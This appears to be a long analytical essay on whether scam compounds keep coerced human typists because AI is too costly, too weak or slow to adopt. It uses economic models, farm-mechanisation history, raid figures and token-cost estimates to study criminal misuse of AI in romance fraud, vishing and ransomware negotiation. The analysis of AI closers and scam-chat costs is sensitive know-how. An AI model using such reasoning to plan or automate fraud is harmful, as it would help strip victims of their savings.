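The covert chatbot had fewer chances to persuade people, which explains part of the difference. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. But the researchers estimate that even the users who did encounter it changed their views less than a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. A passing mention was about 54 words long, compared with 212 for the open argument.

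Elena's occasional remarks about an investment that went well resemble the covert version, and extraction resembles the open one. If the result carried over to fraud, her hints would do little by themselves and the gang would depend heavily on whoever finally made the request, which is much the same as what insiders believe. But an AI made the successful open argument, so the experiment doesn't suggest that the request has to come from a person.

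The comparison shouldn't go much further than that. People lose no money by changing their minds about a policy. The chatbot also had to wait for a suitable subject, whereas Elena can steer the conversation towards money at any time. The chatbot's users thought of it as an assistant rather than a girlfriend. Trust-building is meant to make people more receptive to an open request, but Velez and colleagues didn't test whether weeks of familiarity have that effect.

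### When people have to pay their own money

Debt collectors ask people for money they would rather keep, and AI has done this worse than humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to human callers from the start and others to AI callers until people took over on the sixth day.

By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than human callers, a gap equal to 12% of the overdue payments. After people took over the AI's calls, the gap narrowed to 0.8% by day 30, then barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a person on the first call they answered, and those who promised an AI were less likely to keep their word.

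This resembles what the insiders fear, because a poor early approach did damage that skilled people couldn't fully undo. But the data cover 2021 to 2023, and the AI was primitive. It sorted what a borrower said into one of seven categories and replied from a script, in a voice that people easily recognised as synthetic. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and they cite an earlier experiment in which AI sales callers did as well as proficient humans unless they said at the start that they were AI. That disclosure, which an AI playing Elena would never make, cut their success rate by 80%.

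Weakness in bargaining might matter even if the victim never suspected an AI. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models conceded too much compared with human negotiators. A closer that gave way whenever Martin asked for his money back would be useless to a gang. The results come from simulated negotiations with early-2025 models, though, and the paper proposes fixing the problem by adding separate modules to plan the negotiation and judge decisions.

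There is some evidence that AI used to be worse than people at getting victims to pay, but little evidence that current AI is still worse when victims don't know they are dealing with it. The claim that gangs don't trust AI needs a different kind of test, because it concerns how much damage a mistake would do as well as how often AI succeeds.

### Why the best worker goes last

Economists have a model for work in which one mistake can ruin everything. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality, *q*, which is the share of the product's full value that survives their task on average. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with *n* tasks is:

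*nB* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *B* is the output per worker if everyone does their task perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, output is zero if *q* is zero at any stage, however good the workers at the other stages are.

Multiplication alone doesn't determine who should do which task, since 0.6 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.6. Order matters in another version of the model, where workers act in sequence and discard failures along the way. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. A mistake at the end would have wasted all the earlier work.

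Suppose a gang starts with 100 victims. A junior keeps 60% of the victims they handle and a senior keeps 90%, whichever stage they work on:

| | Lost during trust-building | Lost during extraction | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior builds trust, senior extracts | 40 | 6 | 54 |
| Senior builds trust, junior extracts | 10 | 36 | 54 |

Both arrangements produce 54 paying victims. But in the second, the gang spends a full seven weeks on 36 people who then pay nothing, compared with six in the first. It also uses its senior staff for the longest part of the job.

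In the model, which doesn't include AI, the senior therefore makes the final push. An AI as good as a junior would replace the junior, and the senior would stay. Outsiders who see a person making the final push can infer at most that AI isn't yet the most reliable closer a gang could use, or that the gang doesn't believe it is.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the same idea to machines. In its model, when one task is automated, workers spend the freed time on their remaining tasks and do them better. If AI took over a senior's translation and record-keeping, the senior could give each victim more attention, and AI would have to be even better to replace the senior. Automated trust-building could also bring more victims to the final stage, which would make a good closer more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb warn that when tasks depend on each other, adding up the ones AI could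 do will overstate how many workers it displaces. The claim that 87% of scam labour is ready for automation comes from a similar sum.

Automation may also come in jumps. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can do the neighbouring steps too. A senior scammer who takes over from an AI has to catch up on weeks of conversation, which wouldn't be necessary if the AI also made the final push for money. A gang might therefore leave the final push to people while AI steadily improved, then automate it all at once. Unchanged staffing in the meantime wouldn't mean that AI had stopped improving.

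### An AI that closes as often but fails worse

Even an AI as persuasive as a senior might not get the job. Suppose each takes money from 40 of every 100 victims, and most of the others stop replying. Occasionally, a victim realises what is happening and alerts the bank, which freezes an account that also holds other people's money. This happens with one in 100 of the senior's victims and three in 100 of the AI's. Suppose also that using the AI saves $480 per victim, a figure invented for this example.

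The two closers bring in the same amount, so only the disasters and the saving matter. The gang does better to keep the senior when:

(*d*ₐ − *d*ₛ) × *L* > *s*

Here *d*ₐ and *d*ₛ are the chances of a disaster per victim with the AI and the senior, *L* is what a disaster costs, and *s* is the saving per victim. With these numbers, the gang should keep the senior if a disaster costs more than $24,000:

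| Cost of a disaster | Extra losses with AI, per 100 victims | Saving with AI, per 100 victims | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $48,000 | AI |
| $24,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 | Either |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $48,000 | Senior |

The AI is equally good in every row, so an outsider would be wrong to conclude from the senior in the last row that AI can't persuade people to part with their savings. Failing badly more often is still a limit on the AI's ability, but it limits reliability at a risky task, not persuasion or keeping up a long effort.

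A real gang wouldn't know these rates, either. If an AI closed with 50 victims and caused no disasters, its true disaster rate could still be almost 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 3% at the usual level of statistical significance, a gang would need to try each closer on about 770 victims, each of whom takes weeks to prepare. Few managers would run that trial, so they could easily keep distrusting AI after the weakness that first justified their distrust is gone.

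They may also worry that the AI would make the same mistakes with every victim. Kremer's model assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Ten seniors will probably have different weaknesses, but a single model handling every victim might respond badly to the same awkward question each time.

If distrust of AI is the real obstacle, we would expect gangs to let AI make the final push for the smallest sums first, because failure there loses the least money. The Chinese lender did something similar by permanently leaving its smallest debts to AI. Choi and colleagues calculated that AI was as cost-effective as people on small debts but not on larger ones. Date Bait fits this pattern less well because its human "mentor" handled even the modest early payments, though ChatGPT helped write the messages.

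### Phone calls and ransom demands

Some criminals pay people very well to make phone calls. In February 2026, *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) reported that a hacking group was offering women $500 to $1,000 for each call to a company's IT help desk, apparently to trick staff into handing over login details. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are hiring women for more authentic social engineering scams*, applicants had to answer screening questions, and the pay depended on their "success and hit rate".

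Cheap labour can't explain an offer like that. A need for improvisation doesn't explain it well either, because the group gave callers a script. The group may have thought a human voice would sound more natural than software, or it may not have set up an AI caller. The advertisement doesn't show which, or whether anyone earned the money. A short call to a help desk is also very different from persuading Martin to empty his savings account.

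*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a test of an AI system that made fraudulent phone calls by itself. Once participants knew that the caller was an AI, about 40% rated its voice as mostly realistic, while 35% found it mostly or completely artificial. A gang that tried such a system in 2024 would have had good reason to keep its human callers, but ratings that old are a poor guide to how realistic AI callers sound today.

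At least one extortion gang has already used AI to negotiate payment. Axios' *Ransomware gangs experiment with AI* (2025) reports that Global Group, which locked companies' files and demanded payment, sent its victims to a chatbot to negotiate. The chatbot made threats and raised the demands, according to the security company Picus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* says the chatbot opened the negotiation, and SC Media adds that human gang members could watch and step in.

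Global Group's chatbot also made the final push for money, but this was a much safer job to give to AI. The company already knows that it is dealing with criminals, and its files stay locked even if the chatbot writes something clumsy, so a person can take over with little lost. If an AI playing Elena made a clumsy remark, Martin might realise that she had never existed. Global Group's experiment shows that one gang would let AI ask for money when mistakes did little harm, but not that the chatbot did it well. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes the gang as now defunct, and it is unclear whether the chatbot ever brought in more than a human negotiator would have.

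## Is a coerced worker cheaper than an AI model?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main reason gangs hadn't automated whole conversations. They said a trafficked worker still cost less than access to a model, for which AI companies charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. This is the most direct evidence for the cost explanation, because it comes from people who worked inside the gangs.

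The evidence that a coerced worker is cheaper is also thin. The researchers give the claim one sentence, with no figure for the worker or the model, and don't say how many of the 34 insiders made it. A captive typist probably wouldn't have known what the guards cost, though a manager or an AI specialist might have. The researchers also list lower cost as the first of four reasons for gangs to automate, and they call the existing system of forced labour expensive. Both claims may be true, because walls, guards and bribes cost a lot, but once a gang has paid for them, holding one more captive adds little.

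The cost of AI also depends on how gangs access it. Workers used ChatGPT through consumer accounts, which are free or have a fixed monthly fee, so helping a typist with AI cost almost nothing extra. Replacing the typist meant paying for every message through metered access, which gangs had only begun to try.

### When a task moves to a machine

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labour but need more capital. In the model, only countries with high productivity adopt them. Where wages are low, producers prefer workers to machines that would do the same job.

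Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, built a more general model, in which production consists of many tasks. They rank the tasks by how productive people are at them. If a machine is able to do task *i*, a firm uses the machine when:

*R* < *W* / *γ*(*i*)

Here *R* is the cost of getting one unit of work from a machine, *W* is the wage, and *γ*(*i*) is a worker's productivity at the task. Dividing the wage by productivity gives the cost of one unit of work from a person. If a typist costs $1 an hour and sends 100 messages an hour, each message costs one cent, so a machine is cheaper only if it can send a message for less than that.

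Two limits then determine how far automation goes. Machines can do the tasks up to some point *I*, and they are cheaper than people up to some other point *Ĩ*. The boundary between machines and people, *I*\*, is whichever comes first:

*I*\* = min{*I*, *Ĩ*}

Someone watching a scam compound from outside sees only *I*\*, the point where automation stops. If *I* is lower than *Ĩ*, people do the remaining tasks because AI can't, which is the ability explanation. If *Ĩ* is lower, AI could do more of the tasks, but people are cheaper.

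In the model, a more capable machine takes over more tasks in the first case, but in the second the division of tasks between people and machines shifts only if the price of labour or machines changes. The second case would explain why staffing showed no clear change as AI's scores on long tasks rose, though accounts from compounds arrive too late for this to be more than a hint.

A gang has to consider more than wages. For one worker's share of the chats in one month, it saves money by switching to AI if:

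(*M* + *S*) / *v*ₐ < (*H* + *pD* − *K*) / *v*ₕ

- *M* is the price of using the model, including the replacement of accounts that AI companies ban.
- *S* is the set-up cost, spread over all the workers it replaces and the months the system lasts.
- *H* is the cost of keeping the worker: food, a bed, guards, bribes, any pay, and the recruitment fee spread over the worker's stay.
- *p* is the chance of a raid that month, and *D* is what the gang loses with the worker if one happens.
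- *K* is what the gang collects from the worker in debts, fines and ransom.
- *v*ₐ and *v*ₕ are the numbers of victims that the AI and the worker bring to the point where a senior takes over. They measure quality.

Set-up cost matters much more to a small gang. If a system cost $100,000 and lasted a year, the Myanmar division with about 260 chatters would pay $32 a month for each chatter it replaced, while a team of 12 would pay nearly $700. Ready-made software of the kind Di Girolamo examined should reduce the difference, because a small gang can buy it even if it couldn't afford to build its own.

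Raids, by contrast, favor AI because they mainly raise the cost of using coerced workers. PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* reports that the October 2025 raid on KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, was followed by weeks of demolition. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) shows a compound that its occupants abandoned in January. An automated gang would need fewer people and could keep its computers in several places.

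### What force does to the price of labour

The wage in these models is one that a free person would accept. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modelled an employer who can also spend money on "guns", their shorthand for guards, seized identity documents, political connections and other means of control. A worker takes the job only if:

expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*

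On the right, *ū* is the value of the worker's next best option, and *g* is how much worse the employer makes it to refuse or run away. Suppose a young man's best option at home is worth $400 a month to him, and he would want another $100 to put up with the work. An employer that didn't coerce him would have to pay $500. A gang that makes leaving $450 worse for him has to pay only $50. If its guards and locks cost $120 per worker, it spends $170 in total, $330 less than the other employer.

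Force has its own costs, though, and in the model each increase in control costs more than the last. The employer also has to get effort out of the worker, partly by paying for good results. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite historical and modern evidence that coerced workers often receive close to what comparable free workers earn. The scam network in Poipet kept records of salary deductions, according to OpenAI, so at least some of its workers had salaries.

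Coercion also suits some jobs better than others. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest why it is common in low-skill work that mostly takes effort, and rarer in work that needs care or skills specific to one employer. Making first contact with targets is low-skill work that mostly takes effort. Wu (2025), in *Inside the compounds of Asia’s $10 billion scam industry*, describes trafficked staff who sleep at work and spend 16-hour days texting "hello" over and over. Coercion suits trust-building less well, because the worker has to sound tender while fearing a beating.

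AI reduces this difficulty because ChatGPT can write the affectionate messages and the worker only has to paste them in. A gang can then use less skilled people, and each of them can bring in more victims. This raises *v*ₕ in the inequality and makes a captive worker better value for money. Cheap AI may therefore have given gangs more reason to use forced labour for a while, although it also made the workers easier to replace.

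Gangs aren't simply looking for the cheapest workers, however. Associated Press' *Criminal gangs luring hundreds of thousands of people to work* (2026) reports a warning from the UN migration agency that many of the people gangs traffic are educated English speakers. Such people usually have better prospects elsewhere, so in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model they should take more force or money to keep. Perhaps gangs still think a fluent person chats better than someone who isn't fluent but uses AI. Or perhaps educated English speakers are just more likely to answer online ads for office jobs abroad.

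### What a captive costs and what he brings in

Published accounts show what gangs spend money on, but rarely how much. The compounds studied by Gressel and colleagues provided workspace, food, beds and supplies to several companies at once, and their managers secured protection from local authorities. Newcomers spent weeks in training. Members of the Poipet network discussed recruitment bonuses, and its advertisements promised travel and meals. OpenAI gives no amounts for the bonuses, travel or meals, and advertisements that lure people into captivity aren't a reliable guide to what those people receive.

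The few firm prices are for things a gang needs whether a person or a model writes the messages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs often set up a social media profile with a bought identity, for $70 to $100, and that a copy of a trading site costs a little over $200. These costs mostly cancel out in the comparison. They would matter if platforms banned automated profiles more often than ones run by people, because a gang using a model would then have to keep buying new identities.

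Captives also bring in money through debts, fines, ransoms and sales to other compounds. One insider said a compound had billed workers for "breathing seaside air", and inflated charges like this keep people in debt.

In an extreme case, this income could cover everything the gang spends on a captive. His typing would then cost the gang nothing, and no AI company could charge less. The gang would replace him only if AI brought in more victims, and the fact that it still used him would be very weak evidence about AI's ability.

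Most captives are probably not that profitable. Someone with no money can repay a debt in the gang's ledger only through relatives or through deductions from pay, which return the gang's own money. A gang that frees a worker for ransom also has to find a replacement. *K* is therefore real, but probably smaller than the ledgers suggest.

### What 2.36 million messages might cost

The dating apps in GTG-15001 make it possible to estimate the other side of the inequality, because Anthropic counted roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Suppose that for each message Claude read 3,000 tokens of instructions and chat history and wrote 50. Suppose also that the studio paid $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Then:

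- Reading: 2.36 million × 3,000 = 7.08 billion tokens, or $7,080.
- Writing: 2.36 million × 50 = 118 million tokens, or $590.

The total is about $7,700, or at most 31 cents for each of the 25,000 or more users. Reading accounts for 92% of it, so the cost of an AI lover depends mostly on how much it has to remember.

Three thousand tokens per reply is a reasonable estimate for the first few days of a relationship. In the seven-day trial, the agent's replies were 10 to 30 words long. The notes and recent messages it read before each reply would total roughly 3,000 tokens at that stage, if the daily summaries were short. The total would be much higher after several weeks.

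The estimate of fifty written tokens may be too low, even for replies that short. Anthropic's account shows that Claude reasoned before at least some of them, and AI companies generally charge for reasoning as if it were part of the answer.

The price is the most uncertain part. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the studio used or what it paid. The studio bought access through resellers in China, who may have added a markup. But Anthropic found that services of this kind open accounts with stolen cards and use stolen access keys, so the studio may have paid less than an honest customer would.

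The table varies these assumptions one at a time. Its last column gives the monthly cost of matching one very busy worker, at 2,000 messages a day.

| Assumption changed | Tokens read and written per message | Price per million read and written | Two weeks of GTG-15001 | Per user | One worker's month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 and 50 | $1 and $5 | $7,670 | $0.31 | $195 |
| Model a tenth of the price | 3,000 and 50 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $767 | $0.03 | $20 |
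| Model three times the price | 3,000 and 50 | $3 and $15 | $23,010 | $0.92 | $585 |
| Reasoning before each reply | 3,000 and 500 | $1 and $5 | $12,980 | $0.52 | $330 |
| More to remember | 10,000 and 50 | $1 and $5 | $24,190 | $0.97 | $615 |

A business with 25,000 users could easily afford even the highest total, which is also small compared with the other costs of fraud. At the starting prices, the $70 a gang pays for one false identity would buy more than 21,000 messages.

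### The same work by hand

In the Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), Koorimannil said he chatted with more than 100 people at once. Twenty messages a day to each of 100 people would be 2,000 messages, or one every 29 seconds for 16 hours. Hardly anyone could keep that up without software, so the last column of the table probably overstates the cost of replacing a typical worker. Replacing someone who sent half as many messages would cost half as much.

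Nobody has published what a captive costs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a gang spends $10 a day per worker on food, guards, bribes and other expenses, or $300 a month. A 2% monthly chance of a raid that costs the gang $2,000 per worker adds an expected $40, for a total of $340 a month. If the gang collects an average of $150 a month per worker from debts or ransom, the net cost falls to $190.

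The AI costs $227 at the starting prices, including $32 for its share of the set-up. That is less than the worker costs if the gang makes nothing from his captivity, and more if it makes money from it. A model at a tenth of the price would bring the total to about $52, which is cheaper than the worker in both cases, while one at three times the price would bring it to $617, which is more expensive in both. The insiders could well have been right in one compound and wrong in the next, depending on the model, the guards and the ransoms.

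An AI's replies cost more as a relationship gets longer. If Elena sends Martin 30 messages a day for seven weeks, she sends 1,470 in all. By the last week, an agent like the one in the trial would have to read nearly 50 daily summaries before every reply. Over the seven weeks it might read an average of 9,000 tokens per message, which would cost about $14 in total at the starting prices and $41 at three times those prices. A captive who gives Martin ten minutes a day spends about eight hours on him. At $340 for a month of 16-hour days, those hours cost the gang about $6, or $3 after subtracting debts and ransom.

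For AI to be cheaper than the $6 worker here, the price would have to fall below about 43 cents per million tokens read, if tokens written still cost five times as much. For the $3 worker, it would have to fall to about 24 cents. A careful programmer could lower the bill without waiting for cheaper models, for example by merging old summaries into a shorter one. Many AI companies also charge less for text that a model has to read repeatedly. But a gang that tried the obvious design might easily have concluded that people were cheaper.

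### Why a few dollars shouldn't decide it

The gang hopes to take far more from Martin than either the AI or the worker costs. Losses in these scams frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Gressel and colleagues. Suppose that one conversation in 100 ends in a payment, and that the payment averages $20,000. Each conversation is then worth an average of $200 to the gang, and the $8 difference between the $14 AI and the $6 worker is 4% of that. The AI would earn back its extra cost if it raised the share of victims who pay from 1% to 1.04%.

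The same arithmetic works against AI when AI is cheaper. If AI saved the gang $5 per conversation but lost it one $20,000 victim in every 2,000 conversations, the gang would lose $20,000 to save $10,000. The task-based model leaves out this loss when it compares only the cost per unit of work, because that comparison assumes an unlimited supply of potential victims. A gang that has already found a lonely surveyor with savings should care much more about keeping him than about what it spends on the chat.

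So cost alone is a good reason to keep typists only if the gang thinks AI and people do about equally well. If it had known that the agent earned more trust than trained staff in the seven-day trial, even a $35 premium should have looked like a bargain. Either the gangs didn't believe AI was as good, which would make its ability, at least as managers judged it, part of the explanation, or they didn't know how well it performed, which is closer to slow adoption.

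### From 2024 to late 2026

The insiders were probably right that, in 2024 and early 2025, keeping a coerced worker cost less than running an AI model. Their gangs already had the buildings, the guards and the captives, so dismissing one typist would have saved little more than his food. A model good enough to replace him was also likely to be one of the more expensive ones, because the first models tried for Chatterbox played their part poorly. But the extra expense was small compared with the takings, so although cost was a plausible reason for a gang not to bother with automation, it was a weak reason to reject it after a successful trial.

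By April 2026, at least one business, the studio behind GTG-15001, had found AI cheap enough to use for enormous numbers of conversations. It had to cover its costs from coin sales, without any $20,000 payments. But the studio was comparing AI with freelancers, who could refuse a bad rate, while a gang with captives would be comparing it with forced labor.

Gressel and colleagues expected the price of metered access to keep falling. A gang needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, and an early-2025 model could already spend a week building trust. By late 2026, a gang doesn't need to pay for one of the best models and can run an open one on its own computers. At a tenth of the starting prices, seven weeks of Elena would cost about $1.40, less than half the cost of even the $3 worker. To compete, captives would have to cost very little or be very profitable.

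The cost explanation now looks weak for a gang starting from nothing, which would have to recruit, house and guard its typists before they sent a message. It is stronger for a gang that already holds captives and has paid for the buildings. If a clerk and a captive typist did the same amount of work equally well, a legal employer paying the clerk $4,000 a month would switch to AI at a price nearly 12 times as high as a gang whose typist costs $340. Forced labour can therefore make fraud slower to automate than ordinary office work, even though the gangs have fewer scruples.

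Gangs still seem to be investing in people. Associated Press reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since the crackdown of autumn 2025. If AI were clearly cheaper, a gang that had to start again would have had a good opportunity to use it instead of housing workers. The UN migration agency's caseload was also still growing in July 2026, though that may partly be because more people had escaped or been released.

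The new buildings are weaker evidence than they appear that coerced workers are cheaper than AI, because the people who built them may not decide whether workers or software write the messages. A compound's operator can profit by selling food, beds and protection to the scam companies inside. The operator earns more when the rooms are full, even if a scam company could run its chats for less with software.

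## What happens when cheap workers become scarce?

A sudden rise in the cost of workers would test the cost explanation better than new buildings do. Suppose police free half of a gang's typists and the rest become riskier to keep, while AI companies release nothing new. If the gang then gives its chats to a model that was already on sale before the raid, the model was probably good enough already, and the gang had kept typists because they were cheaper.

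If a gang goes to great lengths to find new typists instead of switching to AI, then AI probably can't do the work well enough, or the gang hasn't worked out how to use it. A gang might also defraud fewer people. That would suggest AI can't do the work well enough, since the gang would be giving up income rather than using AI to earn it.

A moderate rise in the cost of workers can be enough to make AI cheaper. In the earlier invented example, a captive who brought in some ransom cost the gang $190 a month, and AI cost $227. If the monthly chance of a raid rose from 2% to 5%, the captive would cost $250.

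Economists have studied two shocks of this kind on American farms, where it is possible to check which machines were already on sale.

### Tractors after the flood

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters there depended on low-paid Black labourers and tenants, and used both protection and threats to keep them. Tractors could already do much of the planting and cultivation with about 30% less labour than mules and horses, but planters in the South hardly used them.

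*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compares cotton-growing counties that flooded in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood, using 163 counties in four states. In the flooded counties, the Black share of the population fell by 14% between 1920 and 1930, and it stayed lower for decades.

Farms in the flooded counties added machinery later. In 1930, their equipment was worth about as much as expected from the comparison. By 1940, after allowing for differences in geography, the value of equipment in a fully flooded county had risen about 46% relative to a similar dry one. The number of tractors had risen to about 2.6 times the expected figure, or only four extra tractors per hundred farms.

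The gap grew over time. If farmers had simply replaced machines destroyed by the flood with newer ones, it would have appeared immediately and then closed as equipment wore out elsewhere. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no similar change in counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood.

This supports the cost explanation for cotton, because planters had a usable machine but adopted it only after losing their cheapest workers. White newcomers kept the total population roughly steady, so planters had not lost all their workers. The years up to 1940 provide the best evidence, since the mechanical cotton picker spread later and would have changed farming anyway.

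The planters' behaviour also shows a weakness in the test, because they went to great lengths to keep their workers even though tractors were available. Local planters effectively ran the refugee camps, and in May 1927 the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape from one. A desperate search for workers therefore doesn't prove that a machine is inadequate, since coerced labour may still be better value.

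### Tomatoes and strawberries

The second shock came in December 1964, when the US government ended the bracero programme, hoping to improve pay and employment for American farm workers. Under agreements with Mexico, the programme had let American farms hire seasonal workers known as braceros, eventually almost half a million a year. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

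According to the researchers' model, in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal workers, farm wages should have risen by about 12% if farms had kept the same crops and equipment, or 3% if they had only bought more equipment of the same kind. Wages did not detectably rise, and the data were inconsistent with even a 3% increase. Farms also did not hire detectably more American workers.

Farms responded differently depending on the crop. Machines that roughly doubled the tomatoes each worker could harvest had been available since the late 1950s, but few California growers used them. Once the braceros had gone, the machines spread through California immediately. Ohio, where tomato growers had not relied on braceros, did not see a similar jump in their use.

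No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers or citrus. For five of these six crops, Clemens and colleagues found that production in the states that had lost the most workers fell substantially relative to other states, and that the drop lasted.

In 1963, California farms used people to pick both tomatoes and strawberries, although a machine could already pick the tomatoes. A visitor could not have told from the staffing that only one of the jobs could be done by machine, and the difference became clear only after the farms lost their workers.

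Representatives of the states that used braceros most supported the programme to the end, which suggests that Congress did not end it because machines had made braceros unnecessary. In fraud, too, it could be hard to tell whether automation caused the loss of workers or followed it, since a gang that dismissed its typists because AI had replaced them could look much like one that lost them to a raid.

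| Response when labour costs more | Example from the farms | Likeliest reason people did the job before |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a machine already on sale | California tomatoes, quickly; Mississippi cotton, slowly | Cost |
| Produce less | Most of the crops that had no machine | Ability |
| Fight to keep or replace the workers | Mississippi planters in 1927 | Ability, slow adoption, or labour that is still cheap |

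### How many people left the compounds

The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026 were a shock of this kind for fraud gangs. Myanmar's army raided KK Park in October 2025. Cambodia began a campaign in July 2025 and stepped it up in early 2026.

The figures for Cambodia are more complete. The country's scam compounds previously had an estimated 100,000 workers, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026). ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reports that the government said it had raided 624 sites, detained nearly 30,000 suspects, and rescued and deported 58,266 foreigners by 20 August 2026. If the estimate and the deportation figure are both right, more than half the workforce left Cambodia in about a year.

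Neither number is firm, and the government had a strong incentive to report success. The Nation Thailand's *Cambodia scam centres grow despite crackdown, Amnesty says* cites an official total of only about 10,000 repatriated workers, so either the number rose sharply over the summer or the two totals count different things.

Other countries' figures provide a rough check. China said in June that it had repatriated more than 20,000 people linked to scam centres, though some may have come from elsewhere in the region. Indonesia's embassy in Cambodia received 12,940 requests for help getting home. One Vietnamese border province counted more than 1,700 returning workers in six months. The three figures total nearly 35,000, so it is safe to say that tens of thousands left.

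By contrast, the number of compounds that Amnesty International identified as operating in Cambodia rose from 53 in April 2025 to 86 in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) includes a long annex of newly confirmed sites, some of which may have been running for years. By late August, the government was saying that none remained.

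### Moving and rehiring

Many gangs waited or moved. *Southeast Asia’s whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes operations that shut down in January to sit out the raids and released their staff or took them elsewhere. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that bosses set up again in hotels, restaurants and apartments, some in Cambodia and others as far away as Croatia and Nigeria.

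Scammers were soon using at least some of the 25 or more compounds built in Myanmar since the autumn crackdown. The Associated Press found that scammers at 13 or more of these compounds went online through the satellite service Starlink between March and May 2026.

One gang that police caught in Vietnam had rebuilt with dozens of people, even though an app studio had already used Claude to run thousands of romantic conversations at once. The gang rented a hotel in Thanh Hoa province from June 2026, brought its equipment and data from Cambodia, and ran romance scams against people in at least six places, including Japan and the United States. Police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese. It is unclear how many of them were typists, or how much of their chat was written by AI.

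Other gangs looked for people who already knew the work. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work on trafficking in Cambodia, told Le that owners were trying to recruit stranded workers with experience of long scams. Ugandan survivors described returnees who had fallen into debt and then took jobs with Chinese bosses in Madagascar for large joining bonuses.

Recruiters also kept advertising. In late October, one on Telegram offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan. The analyst Moses Ngeth, who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements, considers offers like this typical of recruitment for scam video calls. The offer therefore fits the proof-of-person explanation and is weak evidence about typists. The market for typists resembles the Poipet gang's search for chatters that summer.

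None of these accounts describes a gang that lost its typists and replaced them with AI. But the accounts rely on arrests, job advertisements and former workers, so they are likely to miss gangs that have automated, as are the insider interviews.

### Were workers really scarce?

Rehiring typists would be strong evidence against the cost explanation if they had become expensive, but they probably had not. When the bracero programme ended, nearly all the workers went home to Mexico, where the farmers could not hire them. Cambodia's crackdown instead left tens of thousands of experienced workers on the streets, many without money or documents. OPB's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026) quotes a warning that people like them are at risk of being trafficked again. A gang still operating in the spring of 2026 may therefore have found typists more easily than before.

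The raids made it more expensive to keep hundreds of captives in one conspicuous building. A gang could avoid that cost by using smaller groups of willing workers. The Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group that tracks the industry, has seen more people post CVs that list the languages they speak, the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have managed. Willing workers expect pay and bring in no ransom, but a gang doesn't have to guard them.

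A small operation is also cheap to start. The Vietnamese investigator Ngo Minh Hieu told Le that setting up a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, or under $270 a person. Its owner can buy second-hand phones and computers, and can get scripts, stolen data and money laundering on Telegram. The estimate presumably leaves out wages, but it still weakens the argument that a gang starting from nothing would find AI much cheaper, because that argument depends on the gang having to house and guard captives. A raid would also be a minor expense for a gang that had spent so little.

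The joining bonuses in Madagascar suggest that experienced workers were scarce in some places. But overall, the shock seems to have moved workers around and changed their terms of work more than it reduced their number. Gangs that could still hire cheaply had little reason to try AI, however good it was, so their rehiring fits the cost explanation about as well as it fits the ability explanation or slow adoption.

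The amount stolen would be another clue. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated losses from such scams at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. If a comparable estimate for 2026 were just as high but the workforce were much smaller, each remaining worker would be bringing in more, and AI would be a likely reason. A large fall in losses would look more like the strawberry case, although losses could also fall because police had jailed good closers or closed bank accounts.

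### Better models in the same months

The test also requires AI to stay the same while labour becomes more expensive, but models improved quickly throughout the crackdowns. If gangs had automated their chats in the spring of 2026, nobody could have known whether they did so because of the raids or because the models had improved.

This is less of a problem for the result that was observed. Better models and more frequent raids both gave gangs a reason to automate, yet the gangs that were discovered were still hiring people, which the improvement in AI can't explain.

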